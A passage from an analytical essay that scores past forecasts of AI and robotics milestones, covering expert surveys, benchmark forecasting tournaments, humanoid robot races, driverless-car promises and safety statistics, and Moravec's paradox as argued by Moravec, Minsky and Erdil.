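The largest errors by far were in mathematics. One milestone was to do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, where most students score very little. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. That result meets the milestone about 25 years earlier than forecast.

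The theorem milestone is harder to judge because it requires a machine to come up with theorems publishable in top journals and to prove them "routinely and autonomously". During 2026 AI systems settled many open problems, often with little human help, so their ability to prove such theorems is no longer in doubt. But mathematicians had posed most of those problems. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Around midyear, with dozens of theorems falling to AI, the prediction at first seemed clearly wrong, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. A strict judge could therefore leave the 2016 milestone open, though it couldn't count as late before 2059.

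AI achieved the writing tasks on time or early by smaller margins. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code, could write a sorting program in 2021. One could object that Codex had already read thousands of sorting programs in training, whereas the survey describes a system that receives only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, but Levermore and Alexander both counted it as a success. They disagreed about the school essay, which Levermore marked as unmet in February 2023 and Alexander marked as met that year. The essay came about three years early by the fitted median and on time by the plain median.

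The hit song is the least clear case. Songs credited to AI performers have topped some of Billboard's smaller charts, including one for country downloads in November 2025. But the milestone requires a song "good enough" to reach the main top 40, and chart positions depend on fame and promotion as well as the song. The machine must also produce the complete recording, and outsiders often can't tell how much of a released track a person made.

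StarCraft and Angry Birds show that AI can master a task later than forecast even when the task doesn't require a robot body. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of StarCraft 2 players in 2019, but it received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen, and it could not reliably beat the best professionals. DeepMind then moved on to other problems. Alexander still listed both games as unbeaten in 2023. The table measures their delay only up to that year, because few people were trying afterward and a later success could have gone largely unnoticed. StarCraft may well have been feasible all along by the survey's definition, if a leading lab could have finished the work in a year. The Angry Birds forecast was worse, since the group that gave probabilities had put the chance of success within ten years at 90%.

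### The running race

The milestone that least fits the usual story that forecasts overestimated robotics is a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. In 2016, the respondents' fitted median for this was early 2028, but a robot showed in April 2026 that it could do it.

The evidence comes from a longer race, a half-marathon for humanoid robots in the Beijing district of E-Town. At the first race, in April 2025, operators guided the robots the whole way and only six teams finished, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, more than a hundred teams entered. The winning robot, made by the phone company Honor, navigated autonomously and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

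At the winning robot's average speed, 5 kilometres take 11 minutes and 57 seconds, which is faster than the men's road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The robot averaged that speed over more than four times the distance the milestone required, so the task was clearly feasible even though nobody had staged the 5-kilometre race.

Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that only about 40% of the robots navigated autonomously, while people steered the rest remotely. A remotely controlled robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the rules gave an advantage to autonomous ones. One robot fell at the start and another ran into a barrier. These details don't change the result, because the milestone required only a bipedal body, not autonomy.

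Times in shorter races improved as quickly. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a robot opened the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 by running 100 metres in 9.39 seconds. By the final, four days later, the best time was 8.64 seconds, compared with more than 12 seconds the year before, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). Over 400 metres, the winning robot took 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds less than the human record. Xinhua and Global Times are Chinese state media and have a strong incentive to celebrate these results, but the races took place in public. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) also reports that the robot that ran 9.39 seconds lost its balance just after the finish and crashed.

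Researchers had become more pessimistic about this task shortly before it was solved. In the 2022 repeat of the survey, the median for the race was 2032, six years later than the plain median in the 2016 survey. Robots solved the task about six years earlier than the 2022 forecast. So experts overestimated robotics on the two survey tasks that need hands, but not on the one that needs legs. Rivière and Denain found in commercial robots the same division between handling objects and moving through a space.

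### What three physical tasks can show

Laundry, LEGO and the race are the only physical ones among the 32 tasks, so the survey offers very little evidence about robots. That evidence also depends on how the organisers asked the question.

People asked for the year by which a task has a 50% chance of success usually give earlier forecasts than people asked for the chance of success by a fixed year, as happened with the hit song. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two.

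How late laundry looks depends a good deal on which question was asked. The group that named years put even odds at five and a half years, or late 2021. The other group gave a 55% chance of success within ten years, which implies even odds only around 2025 or 2026. By that second forecast, laundry is perhaps a year late instead of more than four. The second group's forecast for LEGO was similar, with a 57.5% chance within ten years.

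The survey gives strong evidence that experts underestimated machine mathematics, and fairly weak evidence that they overestimated robots. The group that gave probabilities put both the Putnam and the top-journal theorems at 5% within ten years and 20% within twenty. Machines met the Putnam milestone within ten years and, on the lenient reading, the theorem milestone at about ten years. The mathematics forecasts were poor under either version of the question.

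Some language tasks also took longer than forecast. The plain median forecast for a telephone banking service as good as human staff was six years, or mid-2022, but Levermore and Alexander both judged the task unmet in 2023. This was one of the survey's stricter language milestones, closer to the dependable service people usually expect of robots.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents and the same milestones. The new forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came late or on time. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did.

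AI had already reached some of these milestones when the survey went out. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect a machine to be able to win the World Series until 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder than what AI had already done. But that doesn't explain their forecasts for the tasks that ChatGPT could perform when it appeared about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges credited it with five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

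Alexander argues that many respondents had no worked-out view of the individual tasks and picked a delay that sounded reasonable. They gave a task that seemed hard but possible about five or ten years, whatever the year of the survey. If so, the forecast date should move later as time passes. Over the six years from 2016 to 2022, the median task's date moved later by three years. The date for laundry moved by five and a half, from 2021 to 2027, so it stayed about five years away.

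This habit could produce much of the asymmetry even if people were no worse at forecasting robotics than other fields. If they predict that most tasks of seemingly medium difficulty will take five to ten years, their forecasts will be too late for the tasks that a new method soon solves and too early for many of the rest. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which people in 2022 expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did, which is close to what guessing would produce.

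But the median forecasts for mathematics moved much earlier, from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam and from 2066 to 2037 for proving theorems publishable in top journals. The new Putnam forecast was less than two years too late, which made it one of the better forecasts in either survey. While the survey was running, a language model from Google greatly improved on earlier results in competition mathematics, which may have influenced some answers.

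*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the next round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, a year into the public excitement about ChatGPT. Forecast dates had moved earlier since 2022 for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only a year between 2016 and 2022. However, 15 of 18 tasks still had later dates than in the 2016 survey.

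Researchers revised their forecasts unevenly between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who named years, the average expected wait, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by about six years for a machine-written bestseller and about three and a half for the running race. The wait for laundry fell by less than a year and the wait for LEGO rose slightly, but neither change was large enough to distinguish from chance. Researchers had seen machines write well and revised their forecasts for writing, but they saw little reason to revise those for manual tasks.

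They also barely changed their estimate of how long AI would take to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, AI systems began settling open problems in large numbers. They had not applied what they learned from ChatGPT about writing to mathematical research.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Forecasting tournaments often ask about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. A model's result is its percentage of correct answers, which avoids some of the arguments about whether a milestone has happened.

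In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict results on four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics contests, without answer choices. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from high school to postgraduate level.

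When the contest began, the best score on MATH was about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly soon to Steinhardt. On MMLU, they predicted 57%, and the actual score was about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

The other two benchmarks tested vision. One measured how well a program recognises pictures altered to fool it, and the result was somewhat below the median forecast. The other tested whether a program can tell what people are doing with objects in short videos, and the forecast was fairly close. Two benchmarks can't establish much, but the large underestimates were all in language and mathematics.

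The contest's software partly explains the size of the miss. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, one of the forecasters explained that Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter. The forecaster thought a wider range might have included the MMLU result but very probably would not have included the MATH result.

In a second review a year later, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt wrote that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress, not just the amateurs. This evidence is anecdotal, since those experts hadn't registered their forecasts in advance.

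### The tournament of 2022

The largest contest of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to collect forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were experts in these fields or superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

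Four of them concern AI benchmarks or competitions. The table shows how much probability each group had put on what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

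On average, the experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters do well on most questions by resisting exciting stories and assuming that things will change slowly, but that habit made them less accurate here. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

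Forecasters may misjudge new physical equipment in general, not only robots. Like robots, hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines must be financed, built and maintained one at a time, while a better language model can reach millions of users within days. But two technologies are weak evidence for a general rule, and solar panels are an exception, because for many years their price fell faster than most official forecasts predicted.

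The review also found that individual participants did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the recent trend. The median of all participants' forecasts did considerably better than a typical individual's, but showed no advantage over extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-changing quantities or unlikely events, which favours such formulas.

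### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By 2025 forecasters had adjusted, and they no longer always erred in the same direction on digital work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey of predictions for that year with the results. On FrontierMath, which consists of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer desktop, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises. The forecast was 62%, and models reached 82%.

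Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project known for its fast timetable, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The benchmark tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The best score reached only 74.5%, according to the group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Forecasters can evidently overestimate language models too, especially after a run of surprises has led them to expect rapid progress.

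In 2026 the surprises again came mostly from progress that was faster than forecast. The research organisation METR estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80%, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest such task was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

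## Why did driverless cars arrive later than promised?

In the 2010s, company executives made many promises to deliver driverless cars by specific dates, and most of those dates passed without the promised cars. Driving is a form of navigation, the easier half of robotics. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in many cities, but they arrived several years late.

### Six promises

The table scores six well-known promises at the end of 2026.

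| Who and when | Promise | Due | What happened | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | +3 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Nissan's cars still need a driver | At least +6 |
| Ford, 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | At least +5 |
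| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco in 2022, and closed in 2024 | +3 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | About 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 | At least +4 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,000 in October 2026 | At least +6 |

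Brin's promise came closest. In 2017 Google's car project, by then called Waymo, was driving ordinary families around Phoenix, though with an employee behind the wheel. Musk's promise was the furthest off, with the number of cars wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a longer list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017, with a similar result. By the end of 2025, 18 of them had fallen due, and none had come true (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

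These promises are weaker evidence of expert opinion than a survey, because executives gain from naming early dates. Brooks says many Tesla buyers paid in advance for software because the company had told them their cars would soon earn money as taxis. But Ford and General Motors spent billions of dollars of their own, which suggests they believed much of what they said.

### Driverless taxis at the end of 2026

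Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it was running in 15 American cities by October 2026. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record 357,000 rides a week in California in September, but fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. The cars had no rider for almost half of their miles that quarter.

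People still help the cars when they get stuck. Remote staff look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do, and Waymo pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote help was thought to come every few miles. In the Californian regulator's data, which Hubbard analysed, cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles. This count may leave out questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving, but Brooks's figure was much too high unless the count leaves out nearly all of them.

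Tesla is far behind Waymo. It started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In September 2026 it began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). The American road-safety regulator, which was reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones, estimated that there were about 1,000 of them (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven.

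Baidu, the largest operator in China, reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo gave that spring. Chinese operators publish much less about their crashes than American rules require, so the evidence on safety comes mostly from Waymo.

The evidence for Waymo's safety is good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. Waymo chose the method, but it used legally required crash reports and published enough for others to repeat the calculation.

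An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The two analyses probably count different crashes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but both found lower crash rates for Waymo in every city they compared.

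### Why the last problems take longest

A car in training meets common situations, such as red lights, parked vans and people at crossings, thousands of times in its first weeks, so software that learns from examples soon handles them well. The software still has to learn to handle a very large number of odd situations that each rarely happen.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and each turns up once in ten million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once every two years. But a single car would meet some odd situation about every 10,000 miles. If it handled one in ten of them badly enough to hurt somebody, it would have an injury crash every 100,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is one every 265,000 miles, so this car would have injury crashes more than twice as often as a person. A journalist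 on a ten-mile demonstration ride would still have a 99.99% chance of avoiding one.

Progress also becomes harder to measure as the car improves. After engineers remove nine-tenths of the failures, they must drive ten times as far to observe the same number. A company that went from one failure every ten miles to one every 1,000 in three years could easily expect to finish in two or three more years, even though it still had most of the necessary driving to do.

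A rare accident led to Cruise's closure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as would be sensible after almost any other collision, and dragged her along underneath it. Cruise was not open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and shut the company down a year later.

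Some rare events affect every car at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. These requests had worked well in smaller power cuts, but Waymo then changed the software so that the cars would send fewer of them.

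### How many miles would prove it?

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles drive. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, it has to drive far enough without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing so:

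e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 / r ≈ 3.0 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles

Waymo passed that distance in 2026, but it is enough only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. One death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million, even if the driverless car was not at fault.

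Showing that a fleet is only somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more miles. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over a distance in which human drivers would have had H deaths, chance alone makes the count vary by about √H. The expected shortfall of 0.2H has to exceed 1.645√H, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, so H has to be at least 68. Human drivers cover about 5.7 billion miles for that many deaths, and a fleet that drove that far would still have only about a 50% chance of passing the test. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the company was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, 5.7 billion miles would take more than 25 years, during which the software would change many times.

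Companies therefore point to less severe crashes, which are more common. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and that gap is far too large to be luck. It is very likely that Waymo's cars also have fewer fatal crashes, but this isn't proven, because many fatal crashes happen on fast or rural roads, where Waymo has driven little.

The same arithmetic weakens a claim from Tesla. In July 2026 the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a roughly 30% chance of having none.

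Ford and the others had much less evidence when they announced their dates. By late 2016, Google's cars had driven about two million miles on public roads, a distance over which human drivers would average 0.024 deaths. Nobody could have known from that record whether the cars were safer than human drivers or how many years of work remained.

### What Brooks predicted in 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists some of the predictions about driving, robots and AI.

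| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, in 2024, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | Not by July 2026 |
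| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, including its steps | 2026 | Not by July 2026 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps long-term context | 2023 | Not achieved, according to Brooks |

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. That is a fair summary for physical tasks, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right in a slow field. If a parcel robot first works in 2060, Brooks's 2025 date will still count as correct, whereas a median forecast of 2025 would be 35 years too early. His predictions can be wrong only if something arrives early, and he has been reluctant to accept such cases. He acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like the one he had ruled out until 2032, but he did not count it as a miss because people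 still help the cars. The typical ride has no stop for remote help, so this makes little difference to most passengers.

He has also been too pessimistic about more recent developments. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's car without a steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment, but eight months later it was carrying passengers, though in small numbers. He expected Waymo to reach 10 American cities during 2026, but it reached 15.

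Brooks says he both did and didn't see language models coming. He correctly predicted that the next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would grow out of work already published. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. But he calls the date lucky and says he had no idea the big thing would be language models. As late as the start of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic logic. So one of the most accurate critics of robot forecasts had a good sense of how fast new ideas spread, but it didn't help him predict which abilities a new idea would bring.

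### Four clocks

Brooks argues that forecasts go wrong because people confuse processes that run at different speeds. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) distinguishes four. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build within months. Large-scale deployment usually takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale.

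Driving is his main example of slow hardware. He first heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. The idea began to seem practical in 2007, when driverless cars completed a race through a mock town for the American defence research agency DARPA. He rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the cars there. The executives of the 2010s had seen a good demonstration and assumed that deployment would follow as quickly as the publicity suggested.

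Brooks's scheme fits driverless cars better than language models, which came into wide public use within months of ChatGPT's release. Brooks could reply that trying a chatbot is easy, but that companies will take decades to reorganise their work around one. In that case, his third clock starts only when people use a technology in a way that requires reorganisation, and it is little help in predicting how soon they will begin to use the technology.

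*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that treats AI as a normal technology, gives a more optimistic account of the same delay. It argues that there was little reason to doubt driverless cars would eventually be viable, since Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Their spread was slow, just as electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. On this view, governments could have used the delay to plan for drivers who would lose their jobs, even without a precise forecast, but failed to do so.

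This seems right about the years since 2020 but not about the decade before. Google had plenty of money and cars, and Arizona allowed driverless testing, yet the company kept an employee behind the wheel on almost every trip until about 2020. A taxi company has a strong incentive to remove the driver as soon as it safely can, so the cars were probably not reliable enough. Since then, the need for vehicles, depots, permits and local testing has also held back growth, but reliability still matters. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after what Brooks describes as a number of safety incidents, and it began to bring them back only at the end of July.

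Eventual success was also less obvious beforehand than it seems now. In 2004, the economists Levy and Murnane doubted that anyone could program a car to make a left turn. Even someone who was certain that driverless cars would come could not infer from that when they would arrive.

### A wrong forecast about humanoid robots

Forecasters can also go wrong by treating money as a measure of progress. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find products that customers wanted. But investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The company Figure raised more than $1 billion of that at a $39 billion valuation, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier.

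State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that its forecasters had confused whether humanoids would succeed commercially with whether investors would keep funding them. The forecasters still think their doubts about customers may prove right. Investors funded humanoids because models trained on broad data might make general-purpose robots work, without waiting for evidence that customers would buy them. The forecasters now recommend that any robotics forecast state whether it concerns technical ability, repeat orders, unit cost or funding.

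Driverless cars already showed that a technology can attract heavy funding well before it is profitable. In February 2026, investors valued Waymo at $126 billion. In the third quarter, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million.

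## Does Moravec's paradox predict what AI learns first?

Rare situations help explain why driverless cars came late, but not why AI learned to write essays and do mathematics early. Moravec's paradox is supposed to explain both. Its claim that manual skills are hard for machines has held up for almost forty years, but the rest has held up much less well. Moravec also ranked seeing, hearing and common sense among the hardest skills for machines, but computers matched people at recognising faces and transcribing speech years before they matched mathematicians at settling open problems.

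### Moravec's flood

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has given them large, efficient brain regions for both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People find it hard because their brains are bad at it, so a machine can match them without being very good at it either.

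Arithmetic was Moravec's clearest example. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and about equal at chess and theorem proving. He thought it was a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

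Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained how he made such estimates. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

Retina: 10⁶ points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

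Brain: 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

A computer needs all of that power only for tasks the brain does efficiently. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its chess chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, so Moravec inferred that Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth as efficient at chess as at seeing. He thought a person doing general calculation manages less than one instruction per second.

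Moravec therefore expected machines' weakness to be temporary. He pictured human abilities as a landscape and growing computer power as a flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within fifty years. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) predicted that two or three more decades of growth in computing would close the remaining gap. He thought engineers could close it in small steps, as evolution had, without any great new theory.

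The computing power Moravec predicted arrived roughly on schedule, but skilful robot hands did not come with it, so something besides processing speed must have been missing.

### Minsky's building blocks

Marvin Minsky noticed the same puzzle but explained it without appealing to evolution. In *Uncommon Sense*, a chapter of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that a 1956 program solved hard logic problems and a 1961 program solved college-level calculus problems. Researchers could not build a robot that stacked children's blocks until the 1970s.

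Minsky argued that common sense draws on more varied knowledge than expertise does. Neither program contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them similar. A child who builds a house of blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and Minsky thought each kind of knowledge needed its own form of representation. He argued that a novice who had to learn about a few diseases, several kinds of law case, some blueprints and a few orchestral scores would need much longer than a specialist to learn the same amount. People overlook this because, as he wrote in another chapter, *Easy Things Are Hard*, "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

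Steven Pinker's version of Moravec's paradox, that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard, is the catchiest and the least careful. Taken literally, it implies that anything people find difficult should be easy for a computer.

If older skills are harder for machines, as Moravec argued, writing should be fairly easy for them because it is only a few thousand years old. If difficulty instead depends on how much variety a task involves, as Minsky argued, ordinary conversation should be among the hardest tasks because it can turn to any subject.

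### Erdil's argument from the genome

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought Moravec's explanation captured something important but was incomplete. For example, basic communication is an evolutionarily old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil built a stronger version of the explanation in four steps.

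Erdil began by comparing how much information the brain and the genome can hold. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. At one byte each, they hold about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. At two bits per base pair, the total would be 750 megabytes, still more than 100,000 times too small to specify every connection. Evolution therefore cannot have encoded people's skills in their genes connection by connection. It can only have shaped the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and its methods of learning.

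People therefore acquire most of their abilities by learning during their lives. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so an adult's training takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems already use about that much computation or more, and far more data. Where these systems still do worse than people, the brain must have better learning methods.

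Evolution would have improved those methods most for skills that are old and strongly affect survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but reasoning is too recent. Simple communication is old, but Erdil thinks it faced little selection pressure because a good communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly.

Finally, Erdil argues that if natural selection has tuned a skill heavily, almost everyone should be good at it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the average, so they mistake widely shared skills for easy ones. Erdil concludes that the bigger the gap between the best and the average person after equal training, the sooner machines should master the task.

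This step seems the weakest. Under a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however hard they trained. Another replied that people vary little in old skills such as walking and running. A random 30-year-old, they argued, could perhaps walk a marathon in nine hours, about four and a half times the record, but would lose to the best chess players even with four and a half times as long to think. The reply helps explain running, though marathon times and chess results have no common scale. Surgery remains a problem because surgeons differ a good deal in skill, so the variation rule suggests that it will be automated early, while Erdil expects it to resist automation because it takes dexterity.

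The argument also gives an order but no dates. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2030. He assumed that finding learning methods as good as the brain's would take somewhere between the computation developers have already spent, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He treated every power of ten in that range as equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers, or 20%, which he halved to 10% because the model might be wrong. He thought the real chance was significantly higher, since developers can make up for worse methods with more computing. The range is so wide that it is of little use for predicting whether robots will fold laundry in 2028 or 2058.

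### Erdil's list after two years

Erdil published his list of tasks in the last week of 2024, so it has had almost two years to succeed or fail.

| Expected | Task | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Very strong in mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
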